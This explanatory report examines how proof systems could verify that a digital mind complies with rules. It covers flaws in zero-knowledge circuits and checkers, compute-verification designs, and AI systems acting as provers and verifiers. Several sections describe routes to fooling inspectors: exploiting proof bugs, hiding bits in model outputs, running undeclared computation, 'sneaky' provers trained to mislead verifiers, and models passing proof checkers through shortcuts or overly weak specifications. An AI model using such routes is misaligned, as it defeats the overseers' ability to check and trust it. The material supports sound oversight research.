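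These networks were sabotaged. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, measured how much rounding matters without sabotage, using a formally verified program that certifies that small changes to a picture will not change its label. For three ordinary networks, Murray found false certificates only for changes of about two millionths or less, which are far too small to be of interest, and found none at the sizes people normally test. Murray then altered the networks' weights so that rounding errors grew about a millionfold. The digit network's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were now false. For a network that classifies small photographs, at least 7.9 percent of certificates were false.

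To fix this, Murray calculates how far rounding could move the network's outputs and issues a certificate only if the safety margin is larger. The new method rejected every certificate that the search had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per picture. Murray proved the theory in a proof assistant, but the certificates come from separate, unverified Python code.

Converting a digital mind to whole-number arithmetic, as Solberg did with a language model, would also make the proof match what the machine computes, but it would change some of the mind's thoughts.

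### Missing equations

To prove that a single run was correct, a prover shows that a record of the run satisfies a list of equations. Only a correct run should satisfy them all, but developers often leave out a necessary equation, and the verifier can then accept a proof of an incorrect run.

The equations for a program that divides 17 by 5 might require that 17 = 5q + r, where q is the quotient and r the remainder. They must also require that r lies between 0 and 4, or a prover could claim that q is 2 and r is 7. Engineers call a system that lacks such a requirement underconstrained. Ordinary tests would never reveal the gap, because an honest prover always gets 3 and 2.

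Chaliasos, Ernstberger and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, collected 141 vulnerabilities in SNARKs (short non-interactive proofs), reported from 2018 to 2024. Most of the vulnerabilities let a prover get false claims accepted:

| Where the defect was | False claims accepted | True claims rejected | Secrets leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations for a particular computation (the circuit) | 94 | 5 | 0 |
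| Proof system itself | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| Application using the proofs | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| Compiler that produces the equations | 2 | 4 | 0 |

Of the 99 defects in circuits, 95 were missing or insufficient equations. The most common cause was a mistake in translating the program's logic into equations (34 cases). In another 25 cases, the developers had forgotten to restrict an input. These figures cover only the defects people found, so they don't measure how many remain, and many of the reports did not show that the defect could be exploited.

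Developers can avoid writing new equations for every program by using a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM). Its equations describe a simple processor and cover every program the processor can run, so a mistake in them affects all those programs. *Arguzz* (Hochrainer, Wüstholz and Christakis, 2025) tested six zkVMs and found eleven bugs in three of them, including one in a system that had already been audited. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 previously unknown bugs in six leading zkVMs, which the developers have since fixed. Its tool targets rare cases such as division by zero, where many zkVM bugs occur, and also tampers with the record of a run to check whether the equations still accept it. The tool found only 25 of 37 known bugs.

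Other tools do worse on complete systems. Kolozyan and colleagues ran six of them on 70 real vulnerabilities in circuits. Together, the six tools detected 45.7 percent of the vulnerabilities when the faulty code was isolated, but only 19.6 percent of those the researchers could test inside the original project.

Some defects can also be exploited without leaving a trace. Zcash is a cryptocurrency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide who pays whom. On May 29, 2026, the security engineer Taylor Hornby, working with the AI model Claude Opus 4.8, found that one of Zcash's circuits had been underconstrained since May 2022. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026), in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, explain that anyone who knew of the flaw could have created unlimited counterfeit money. They think it unlikely that anyone did, because expert cryptographers had missed the flaw for years, but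 the system's privacy prevents anyone from confirming this through cryptography alone.

An inspector whose proof system hid everything about a mind would be in the same position after such a discovery. Four years of accepted proofs would be little evidence of compliance. If the mind had kept the data behind its old commitments, it could prove its computations from those days again with corrected equations. But it would have to keep all that data for as long as anyone might find a flaw.

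### Faulty checkers

The program that checks the proofs may be wrong even when the equations are right. OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK* (2026) describes a checker for the cryptocurrency Dusk that used four values from the prover without comparing them with the trusted data it already held. A dishonest prover could have got it to accept a proof of any false statement. In March 2026, a lottery called FoomCash lost $2.26 million. According to Rekt's *The Unfinished Proof* (2026), the operators had skipped a step when setting up the checker, which left two of its constants equal and made its results meaningless.

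Anyone who uses a checker also needs a way to repair it. About $2 million disappeared from an old Aztec payments product in June 2026. The Block's *Aztec investigates $2 million exploit of deprecated payments product* (2026) reports that the company had retired the product years earlier and could no longer control it. A mind's inspector should therefore be able to replace the checker and withdraw old approvals. But someone with that power could also install a checker that rejects every proof from a mind they dislike, so the mind has a stake in who holds that power.

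Faults can also harm an honest mind directly. In 14 of the 141 cases that Chaliasos and colleagues collected, the defect could make the system reject true claims, so a mind might look noncompliant because of someone else's programming error.

### Assumptions that may fail

The soundness of argument systems also depends on assumptions about what a prover cannot compute, and removing the interaction adds another assumption. In 2025 researchers showed that the Fiat–Shamir method of removing interaction can fail for a practical protocol. In the survey by Kolozyan and colleagues, only 25 percent of practitioners thought that existing tools adequately covered faults in this step.

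The assumption that a problem is hard to solve can also fail suddenly. SIKE, an encryption method meant to resist quantum computers, had reached the fourth round of the US government's search for new standards when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022. Their attack recovered a secret key for SIKE's smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Argument systems also depend on assumptions that certain problems are hard. Castryck and Decru published their attack, but a digital mind that found a similar weakness in its own proof system would not have to disclose it.

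The inspector could avoid such assumptions by using sum-check or the layered protocol without hashing. This would not address missing equations, which made up most of the recorded defects, because sum-check verifies a claim about a polynomial without checking that it is the right polynomial.

Necula and Lee's checker took up about five pages, so several people could read all of it. Many modern proof assistants also rely on a small core that checks every step. But the inspector must also trust the specification, the model of the machine and any software that translates between them. Kolozyan and colleagues found that no zkVM has a formal proof covering the whole system. Most existing proofs cover only the equations for the processor's instructions, and several are for versions that nobody uses any more. These proofs are still useful, and one attempt to verify a circuit uncovered a critical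 bug in it. Kolozyan and colleagues recommend repeating the proofs automatically whenever the software changes.

An inspector could also require two proofs of the same claim, from systems built by separate teams. To cheat, the mind would need a flaw in each system that let through the same false claim. But if the second system took as much computation as the first, the mind that spent $3,000 a day on proving every second would now spend $6,000. An honest mind would also be exposed to bugs in both systems. And if both teams start from the same mistaken predicate, they will both prove the wrong thing.

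### Which program the proof is about

People write programs in languages such as Rust, and a compiler translates them into machine code. A zkVM proves that the machine code ran correctly. If the compiler made a mistake, the proof is still valid, but the machine code does not do what the source code specifies.

Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026), in *Proving the Wrong Program*, tested 88 known compiler bugs on SP1, a widely used zkVM. In 48 cases the compiled test program produced a wrong output, which SP1 would have proved as readily as the right one. The bugs affected existing programs much less. Tan and colleagues compiled 13 of these programs with faulty and corrected compilers. The machine code was identical in 447 of the 552 successful comparisons, and in the rest the two versions either had the same code in a different layout or agreed on every input tried.

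They then asked an AI agent to trigger a known compiler bug in each of 20 projects by proposing harmless-looking improvements. It succeeded in 11, at a median cost of about $40 per project. It found 12 such changes: four led to a wrong output and eight made the program fail on a valid input. Each change was correct as written, so neither careful reading nor a formal proof about the source text would have revealed the problem.

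The flaws found by Murray and by Tan and colleagues rarely cause problems by accident, but someone can exploit them deliberately. Experience with ordinary software will therefore make proofs look more reliable than they would be with a mind that wanted to deceive its inspector. An inspector who already trusted the mind would have less need for proofs.

Tan and colleagues advise developers to treat the compiler as something they have to trust and to track its known bugs. Proving the property about the machine code itself, as Necula and Lee did, removes the need to trust the compiler.

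### Tying a proof to what happened

A correct proof about the right machine code still shows only that this program, given this input, produces this output. It doesn't show that the program controlled what a digital mind actually did. The mind could act under one program and later produce a proof about a compliant run of another. An inspector who received every message the mind sent could compare them with the outputs in the proof, but a mind usually sends most of its messages to other people.

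In June 2026 Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, proposed a way to connect claims about AI computations with physical evidence. The design is for rival countries that want to check each other's data centers without revealing their secrets, and Cankaya presents it as a working draft. It works as follows:

1. Simple devices that nobody can reprogram, called network taps, sit on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside. They hash all the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes.
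2. The prover keeps the traffic itself, or a way to reproduce it, and lists the computations that it says produced it.
3. The verifier later picks some of the hashes at random. The prover has to put the matching data into an isolated set of computers inside its own building.
4. Those computers check the data against the hashes, rerun the claimed computations and see whether they produce the recorded traffic.

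The hashes commit the prover to what passed through the cable before it knows which parts the verifier will pick. A false account of the day would have to reproduce the real traffic. Cankaya would replace the reruns with zero-knowledge proofs if those become practical enough, but the taps would still be necessary because a proof cannot establish what passed through the cable.

Neither side has to trust the other's chips. At least three separate computers do the checking, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party, and no result leaves the room until they agree. A fast, untrusted processor can do the heavy calculation. A small trusted computer gives it the inputs but not the expected answer, then compares the two answers itself, so the processor cannot copy the expected one.

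Random checks of this kind miss most brief violations, just as an audit of 1 percent of a mind's seconds would. Cankaya relies on deterrence, assuming that a country caught even once would face severe consequences. But a mismatch might also come from a cosmic ray or a software bug. Treating every mismatch as a violation would soon punish innocent parties, while excusing mismatches too easily would make cheating safe. Cankaya leaves the procedure for distinguishing errors from violations to negotiation, though its outcome could decide whether a digital mind keeps running.

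### Computation that nobody declared

The taps record what leaves the servers, but a prover with spare capacity could run a forbidden program inside them alongside the declared one.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes to make such a program less useful by limiting what it can send out. All traffic passes through a device that records commitments to it. The verifier picks outputs at random, and the prover must show that a permitted computation predicts them well, because whatever that computation cannot predict might carry a hidden result.

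For example, suppose a permitted computation predicts an AI model's words exactly, except that once in every hundred words, rounding leaves a choice between two equally likely ones. Each choice can carry one bit, so a million words can carry 10,000 bits, or about 1,250 characters of plain text. This is far too little to leak a large AI model, but a four-digit door code takes only 14 bits, so 1,400 words could reveal it. The method therefore suits rules about large secret projects better than rules about small secrets.

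An accepted proof about a machine's network traffic also doesn't rule out harm that stays inside the machine. If a digital mind used spare capacity to create and mistreat other minds, the traffic could look normal. A verifier would then have to show that there was no spare capacity. In one method Cankaya describes, the verifier fills the machine's memory with random data and demands randomly chosen pieces of it at short notice. If the machine answers correctly and fast enough, it must be storing the data, which leaves no room for anything else. This takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a large group of processors and hours for its disks. A digital mind on those machines would first have to stop running and move its own memory elsewhere.

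Even then, a mind could create another mind within its own declared computation. The proof would cover every number in that computation, but it would not reveal the second mind unless the predicate could detect a mind from those numbers.

Much of this technology remains untested. Cankaya notes that nobody has yet used the timing of answers over a network to show that data is in one server's memory rather than a neighboring server's. It is also unclear how much of a data center's ordinary traffic could be reproduced by reruns. Cankaya expects that, to be politically and commercially acceptable, the equipment would have to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

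A mind may find the physical conditions harder to accept than the price. The design requires controlled entry to the building, regular inspections and sensors that detect radio or sound signals. A mind that rented ordinary computers around the world could still prove what each declared run had done. But to show that it had no undeclared runs, it would have to stay on machines in a guarded building, with the inspector's taps on every cable to the outside.

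## Experiments with AI systems as provers

Completeness guarantees that an honest prover can convince the inspector of a true claim, but that prover may be far more capable than any real mind. If a digital mind obeys every rule but can't produce the proofs, the inspector rejects it along with the minds that break the rules. Researchers have tested AI systems as provers on claims about arithmetic, exam questions and computer programs.

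### Models trained to prove their answers

A self-proving model gives an answer and then proves to a fixed verifier that the answer is correct. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) introduced the idea and tested it on the greatest common divisor (GCD), the largest number that divides two given numbers. To prove that the GCD of 84 and 30 is 6, the model sends the whole numbers −1 and 3. The verifier, a short ordinary program, checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30 and that (−1) × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides this sum, so no common divisor is larger than 6. A model that answered 3 instead could not prove it, because adding whole-number multiples of 84 and 30 always gives a multiple of 6.

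This verifier never accepts a wrong GCD, whatever the input or the prover. Completeness, however, holds only on average. Amit and colleagues measure how often a model both answers correctly and gets its proof accepted on inputs drawn from a given distribution. A model that succeeds 96 percent of the time may still fail on every input of a particular kind.

The model was a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters, trained on numbers up to 10,000. In transcript learning, the model learns to reproduce examples of correct answers with accepted proofs. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, it writes its own proofs and learns from the ones the verifier accepts. This works only if the model already succeeds sometimes. In annotated transcript learning, the examples also show steps of Euclid's algorithm, the usual method for calculating the two numbers in the proof.

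| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated transcript learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

For more than a third of the inputs, the model trained with plain transcript learning gave the right answer without a proof the verifier would accept. Verifier feedback raised the share of proven answers slowly, over four million training steps, while annotated transcript learning took only 100,000. Models trained on annotated transcripts also proved some answers that take more steps of Euclid's algorithm than their training examples had shown.

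Each task needs its own trained model. GCDs are also an easy case, because a short program can calculate the proof every time, and a model that could run it would not need the training. Training matters more where nobody knows a general method for finding proofs. Developers of large language models have since widely adopted a version of reinforcement learning from verifier feedback.

### Verifiers that learn

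Amit and colleagues could write their verifier by hand because mathematicians know exactly what makes a GCD correct. Nobody can write one by hand that checks whether a program matches its English description. In prover–verifier games, which Cem Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, the verifier is also a neural network, and it learns by playing against the prover.

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, extended these games to longer conversations and several provers. They proved that the two networks form a valid proof system exactly when they are close to an equilibrium of a game in which the verifier commits to a strategy first, the prover responds as well as it can, and the verifier's score depends on its worst mistake.

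Actual training falls short of this because it usually reduces the average number of mistakes on a set of examples, whereas soundness also rules out rare mistakes. Training may also fail to find the equilibrium. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that the strong results of complexity theory do not carry over to trained networks, and that the method in its current form does not guarantee safety. They also point out that the method involves training a powerful prover to mislead a weaker verifier at least some of the time.

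In one experiment, the networks had to decide whether two graphs with about ten points each were the same apart from how their points were labeled. The verifier was too weak to decide this alone, but it could pick a random point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. With this help, it learned to recognize matching graphs almost perfectly.

The other experiment used human-written solutions to programming problems. For each problem, GPT-4o-mini put a subtle bug into one of two solutions, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o then acted as the prover, and GPT-4o-mini acted as the verifier, which had to say whether a given program was correct. After eight rounds of training, the best protocols made the verifier about 11 percent more accurate than one trained to judge alone. Part of this gain may come from a weakness in the training method, which tended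 to make verifiers reject too often. When Hammond and Adam-Day corrected this, the lone verifier became much more accurate as well.

*On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes conditions under which a learned verifier accepts no false reasoning on most problems from a known distribution. This is closer to soundness, but a dishonest prover that could choose its claims would look for the problems on which the verifier may still accept false reasoning.

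### What checkable answers cost in accuracy

An AI system that has to make its answers checkable may give worse answers. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using grade-school math problems and models from the GPT-4 family. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its written solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate at it.

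Kirchner and colleagues then used a prover–verifier game with several rounds. In each round, a small verifier first learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then trained in two roles, earning rewards for convincing correct solutions as the "helpful" prover and for convincing incorrect ones as the "sneaky" prover. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier, and people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. They got worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, though this finding comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

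The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power, but training became unstable at a ten-thousandth. When the two had equal computing power, the verifier did not become harder to fool, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes. The researchers required soundness only against provers from the same model family and tested it with a few kinds of attack, and an inspector could not count on a digital mind to stay within those limits.

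The helpful prover was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60 percent and the other model's at 80 percent. To avoid the loss, they train a solver only to find correct answers, then use a second model, the translator, to rewrite each solution in a form the verifier can check, without changing the answer.

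On 1,024 test problems, the solver scored 57.0 percent alone and 56.9 percent with the translator. A model that Kim and Lee trained with the ordinary game scored 22.3 percent. They note that this model had no chance to reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of the gap. They used small, old models (Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters as solver and translator) and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

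Dividing the work between a solver and a translator would suit a digital mind, which could think in any way it liked and translate only the results. But a translation counts as faithful if it ends in the solver's answer, even if the solver found that answer in a completely different way. This is good enough for a math problem but would not help with a rule about why a mind did something.

### Language models as verifiers without training

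*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tests a similar exchange using commercial models with no extra training. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and supports its answer with three to five claims that can be checked separately. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges the weakest claim. After a challenge, the prover may defend its answer or change it. If there is no verdict after 12 turns, the answer counts as rejected.

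Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, later sorted the results by whether the prover's first answer was right, which gives a rough measure of soundness and completeness. In the table, "accepted" means the verifier accepted the first answer and the prover never changed it. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The other test used 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields.

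| Test | Prover and verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
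| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

GPT-5.4-mini accepted very few wrong answers, but it also failed to accept almost half of the right ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku was no more likely to accept a right answer than a wrong one. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged claims it partly understood and accepted the ones it could not evaluate. The verifier in the sum-check protocol does not have this problem, because it only does arithmetic and needs no knowledge of the subject.

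The benefit of the questioning is also unclear. When Sedoc and colleagues asked Sonnet each GPQA question eight times and kept only unanimous answers, 72 percent of the answers remained, and 91.5 percent of those were right. For the exchange between Sonnet and Haiku, they report that the verifier accepted 77 percent of the answers, and 84.2 percent of those were right. The later paper, which the table follows, reports only 108 accepted answers out of 198, of which 93.5 percent were right.

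Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer on purpose. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 cases, and in 18 of 198 when Sonnet also knew that the verifier was a smaller model. The difference could be due to chance. These rates are low for such a simple verifier, but Sonnet was following a one-time instruction. A prover trained against the same verifier might fool it more often, as the sneaky provers did.

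### People as verifiers

Zhang and colleagues work out what a human inspector, who gets tired and makes mistakes, can still conclude from questioning an AI. Suppose the inspector carries out a check correctly with probability at least c, and a false claim passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q. Then the false claim passes with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The inspector multiplies together the limits for all the passed checks, accepts the claim once the product falls to a chosen error level, say 5 percent, and rejects it if any check fails. The inspector then accepts a false claim at most 5 percent of the time, whatever the AI replies.

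One of their examples is a conference schedule that has to meet 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks one of them, checking a random requirement finds the problem with probability 1/100. If the organizer carries out 90 percent of checks correctly, a bad schedule passes each check with probability up to 0.991, so the organizer needs 332 passes in a row. But each check is another chance for a mistake that rejects an honest AI's good schedule. The method guarantees only a 0.9^332 chance of accepting a good schedule, which is practically zero. The real chance is higher, because not every mistake makes a good schedule look bad.

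Better checks help more than additional ones. To check a claimed product of two matrices, one can multiply the matrices again or use a test by Rūsiņš Freivalds, which multiplies each matrix only by a random list of 0s and 1s. A wrong product passes one round of the test at most half the time. If a person is as reliable as Zhang and colleagues assume, redoing the multiplication once accepts a wrong product up to 6.2 percent of the time. Five rounds of the test take the same total effort, lower that maximum to 3.3 percent, and still accept a correct product at least 91 percent of the time.

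No people took part in this work, so the reliability figures are assumptions. Zhang and colleagues also say that their guarantees may not be available for claims about a program's behavior on every input, which a proof of compliance usually has to cover.

### AI-written proofs about software

AI provers have recently improved most at proving claims about every input, with a proof assistant as the verifier. Lean and similar tools check every step, so an argument's persuasiveness doesn't affect whether they accept it. Completeness depends only on whether the AI can find a proof.

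VeriContest is a collection of 1,007 programming problems, each with a Rust program and a precise specification of what the program should do. Its makers published it in May 2026 and reported that the best model they tested, GPT-5.5, could prove only 13.95 percent of the programs correct in one attempt. In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all of the programs correct.

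Opus worked under different conditions. It wrote its proofs in Lean instead of Verus, the benchmark's own system, and could test drafts freely and submit each proof for an official check up to 40 times. But when Serbanuta and colleagues ran Opus under the benchmark's Verus rules on the 50 problems with the longest known proofs, it failed on only one, so much of the improvement probably comes from the newer model.

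The 1,007 programs gave 1,325 theorems. Three copies of Opus, working in parallel, proved them in about 35 hours for $1,792. Half of the proofs took less than 3.4 minutes, and 944 passed their first official check. In a second run, GPT-6 Luna, a small and cheaper model, tried every theorem first and proved 1,146 of them. Opus proved the rest, and the recorded cost fell to $643.

One of the programs reverses the digits of a whole number and returns 0 if the result is too large to store. Its theorem covers all of the roughly four billion possible inputs. Opus needed a loop invariant to prove it, something Necula and Lee still had to write by hand in 1996. The invariant Opus found is, in essence, that continuing from the current state always leads to the right answer. Opus finished the proof in about two minutes.

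AI provers have also worked on much larger projects. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) tested an agent called Aria on thousands of lemmas, the intermediate results used to build a long proof, including 4,257 from the core of Iris, a framework for proving properties of programs that do several things at once. Aria proved between 73 and 79 percent of the lemmas in each project on the first attempt, and usually needed few retries for the others. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents working in parallel moved an entire verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks. In both cases, people had already worked out what to prove and how to divide it up.

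### What people still had to specify

Deciding what to prove remains the harder part. VeriContest reports that GPT-5.5 wrote a correct program from an English description 92 percent of the time but a correct specification only 48 percent of the time. In the October experiment, the specifications came with the benchmark and experts had reviewed them, but they still had to be translated for the new system. A program translated 768 of them, and AI agents translated the other 239. The benchmark's tests confirmed 658 of the translations. For 178 of the translations that the tests could not cover, the reviewers looked at only a sample of 40 and found no errors in it.

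A model that writes its own specification can make its task easier. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) notes that models do write specifications that are too weak, and that the proof shows only that the code meets the specification the model chose. If a digital mind drafted its own norm predicate, an inspector would have to read it at least as carefully as a contract drafted by the other side.

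Models also find gaps in how people check their proofs. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes a project in which the checker accepted 34 of 71 tasks without a real proof, because of a shortcut in a definition. In another study, an audit rejected 19 of 44 proofs that Lean had compiled, because they used a placeholder that tells Lean to assume the result. Serbanuta and colleagues prevented this by banning such placeholders and extra assumptions, and by rejecting any submission that changed the theorem by even one character.

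### Claims about a system's own computation

In nearly all these experiments, the AI proves something about a math problem or program it was given, whereas a digital mind would have to prove things about itself. The closest working examples are proof systems for language models, such as Solberg's Sable, but in these, separate software, not the model, generates the proofs from the numbers in the model's calculation. The small transformers that Gross and colleagues studied also didn't help prove their own accuracy, and researchers had to work out how they functioned.

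A language model's own account of its thinking is unreliable. Zhang and colleagues cite studies showing that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, and that its written reasoning can leave out factors that biased it. A mind with the same limitation could be honest and still give an inspector a false account of why it acted.

This matters less for a monitored mind, because the proof has to cover only the monitor. The monitor is much like the programs in VeriContest, so an AI could probably write the proof for a few dollars. A prover's skill with loop invariants would help little with proofs about the mind itself if the mind consists of learned numbers.

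Lean accepts a valid proof from anyone, so a mind that was bad at mathematics could still comply by paying a better prover to write its proofs. But the other prover would have to read the mind's program to prove anything about it.

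## What a compliance proof reveals about a mind

The inspector never has to read the mind's program, though a prover that the mind hires does. With a zero-knowledge proof, the inspector learns only that the claim is true. The 1985 paper that introduced interactive proofs also introduced zero knowledge and defined it exactly.

### Proving without showing

Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson published the standard example in 1986. Take a graph with four points, A, B, C and D, and five lines, AB, AC, BC, BD and CD. The prover claims that three colors are enough to give every line ends of different colors. It knows such a coloring (A and D red, B green, C blue) and wants to keep it secret. Each round has four steps:

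1. The prover shuffles the colors at random, for instance turning red into blue, blue into green and green into red. It then commits to the new color of each point separately, which is like sealing four notes in four envelopes.
2. The verifier picks one of the five lines at random.
3. The prover opens the two envelopes for the ends of that line.
4. The verifier checks that they contain two different colors.

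Anyone can color four points, but with thousands of points, finding a coloring may take far too long.

Suppose the graph also had a line from A to D. Every pair of points would then be joined by a line, so three colors would not be enough. Whatever colors a cheating prover put in the envelopes, at least one of the six lines would have the same color at both ends, and the verifier would pick such a line at least one time in six. The prover's chance of passing 100 rounds is therefore at most about one in 83 million. A graph with more lines needs more rounds, because the verifier is less likely to pick a single bad line.

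An honest prover reshuffles the colors every round, so the verifier sees two different random colors each time and cannot piece the coloring together from several rounds. To prove that no other analysis would reveal it either, cryptographers describe a simulator, a procedure that fakes the conversation without knowing the coloring. The simulator guesses a line in advance, say BC, seals two different random colors for its ends and puts anything in the other envelopes. If the verifier picks BC, the simulator opens the two envelopes and keeps the record of the round. Otherwise it erases the attempt and starts again. With five lines, it needs about five attempts per round.

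A protocol is zero-knowledge if a simulator like this exists for every verifier with realistic computing power, including one that breaks the rules, and nobody can feasibly distinguish the faked records from real ones. If the claim is true, the verifier could therefore have produced everything it saw on its own. A cheating prover cannot fake a proof this way because it cannot erase failed attempts from a live verifier's memory.

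The inspector also can't use a record of the conversation to convince anyone else, since the inspector could have faked it. This further protects a digital mind, but the protection disappears if the mind uses the Fiat–Shamir method, because anyone who obtains a copy of the resulting message can confirm the claim for as long as the copy exists.

The coloring protocol can prove more than claims about graphs, because a fast procedure can turn any claim that has a short certificate into a graph that can be properly colored with three colors exactly when the claim is true. A digital mind could convert a claim about yesterday's run into such a graph and prove the claim without revealing any of its memories. Working systems such as FlashProve use more efficient methods.

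How long the secrecy lasts depends on the commitment scheme. With some schemes, an inspector who stores the commitments and breaks the scheme decades later can read everything in them. Other schemes hide the contents perfectly, but a prover with unlimited computing power could open the same commitment in two different ways. No scheme prevents both. A mind can therefore have permanent secrecy only if its inspector accepts an argument system, which is sound only against provers with limited computing power.

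### Comparing warheads without measuring them

Arms control has a similar problem with physical objects. Before a country dismantles a nuclear warhead under a treaty, inspectors need to confirm that the warhead is real without learning how it works. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a solution in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014).

Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains the idea with two cups of marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that the cups hold the same number without revealing it. If each cup holds 37, she brings two buckets that already hold 63 each. Bob decides which cup she empties into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. He knew he would see 100 if Alice was honest, so the count gives him no information about the 37. If the cups held 37 and 30, Alice could prepare buckets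 with 63 and 70, but half the time Bob would pair them the wrong way and count 107 and 93.

In the real protocol, a beam of neutrons passes through the inspected item onto an array of detectors. The country that owns the warhead has secretly preloaded the detectors with the negative of the image a genuine warhead produces. If the item is genuine, the image and the negative add up to the count the beam would produce with nothing in its way, apart from random noise. The inspector chooses which preloaded array to use on the item and which to use on a reference warhead. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50 percent after one round and 95 percent after five.

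The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations. Physicists later tested the method on covered patterns of aluminum and steel cubes, using seven detectors that record neutrons as bubbles in a gel. The pattern that matched the reference produced about the expected 1,200 bubbles, with only random variation. Three altered patterns clearly failed. In a fourth, an aluminum cube replaced a steel one, and a matching pattern would give such a result by chance about once in 77 tests. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the threshold the two sides have agreed on. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, tested a related imaging system in twenty laboratory trials and judged that it would raise an alarm often enough to encourage countries to comply.

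The test shows only that two objects match. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, points out that all the items could match and still be empty containers. The inspectors therefore need one warhead they already trust, such as one they picked from a deployed missile. A digital mind could similarly prove that its program matches an approved one. But someone would first have to establish that the approved program complies, and a mind that learns would soon stop matching it.

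Physical versions also leak information in ways that the mathematical protocol does not. When an item fails, the detectors show part of the secret preloaded negative. The physicist John Finney told Physics World that he liked this feature because it discourages the host from cheating. But an honest mistake can also expose the negative. If the beam never came on, the inspector would see all of it. Marleau and colleagues add that a slight, constant misalignment could gradually reveal the design over many inspections, even if the item passed every one.

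Glaser and Goldston suggest letting the host look at the detectors before the inspector does. To stop the host from altering the results, someone photographs the detectors beforehand and leaves the film undeveloped. The host checks in private that nothing secret is visible and then releases the detectors, which the inspector can compare with the developed photographs. The film serves as a commitment. A digital mind could likewise commit to a proof and check it for leaks before sending it. But an inspector would have to decide what to conclude if the mind committed to a proof and never released it.

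### What the inspector still learns

A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that a claim is true, but that can be sensitive even when the claim is a single true-or-false statement. Proving "None of my messages yesterday contained a threat" reveals very little about most minds. But if a mind proves to its employer that it does not want to leave, the employer learns how strong the mind's bargaining position is.

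Several claims together can reveal much more than any one of them. Suppose an inspector wants to know which of 1,024 colleagues a mind trusts most, and numbers them from 0 to 1,023. The inspector asks the mind to prove whether the most trusted colleague's number is at least 512. If it is, the next question is whether the number is at least 768, and otherwise whether it is at least 256. Each answer halves the remaining possibilities, so ten answers identify the colleague, and 33 would be enough to identify one person among everyone alive. All ten proofs can be perfectly zero-knowledge, because each reveals only its own claim.

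Reading an entire mind this way would take far longer. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, so an arbitrary memory of 10^15 bits would require at least 10^15 questions. The danger is to particular secrets for which the inspector already has a list of possible answers.

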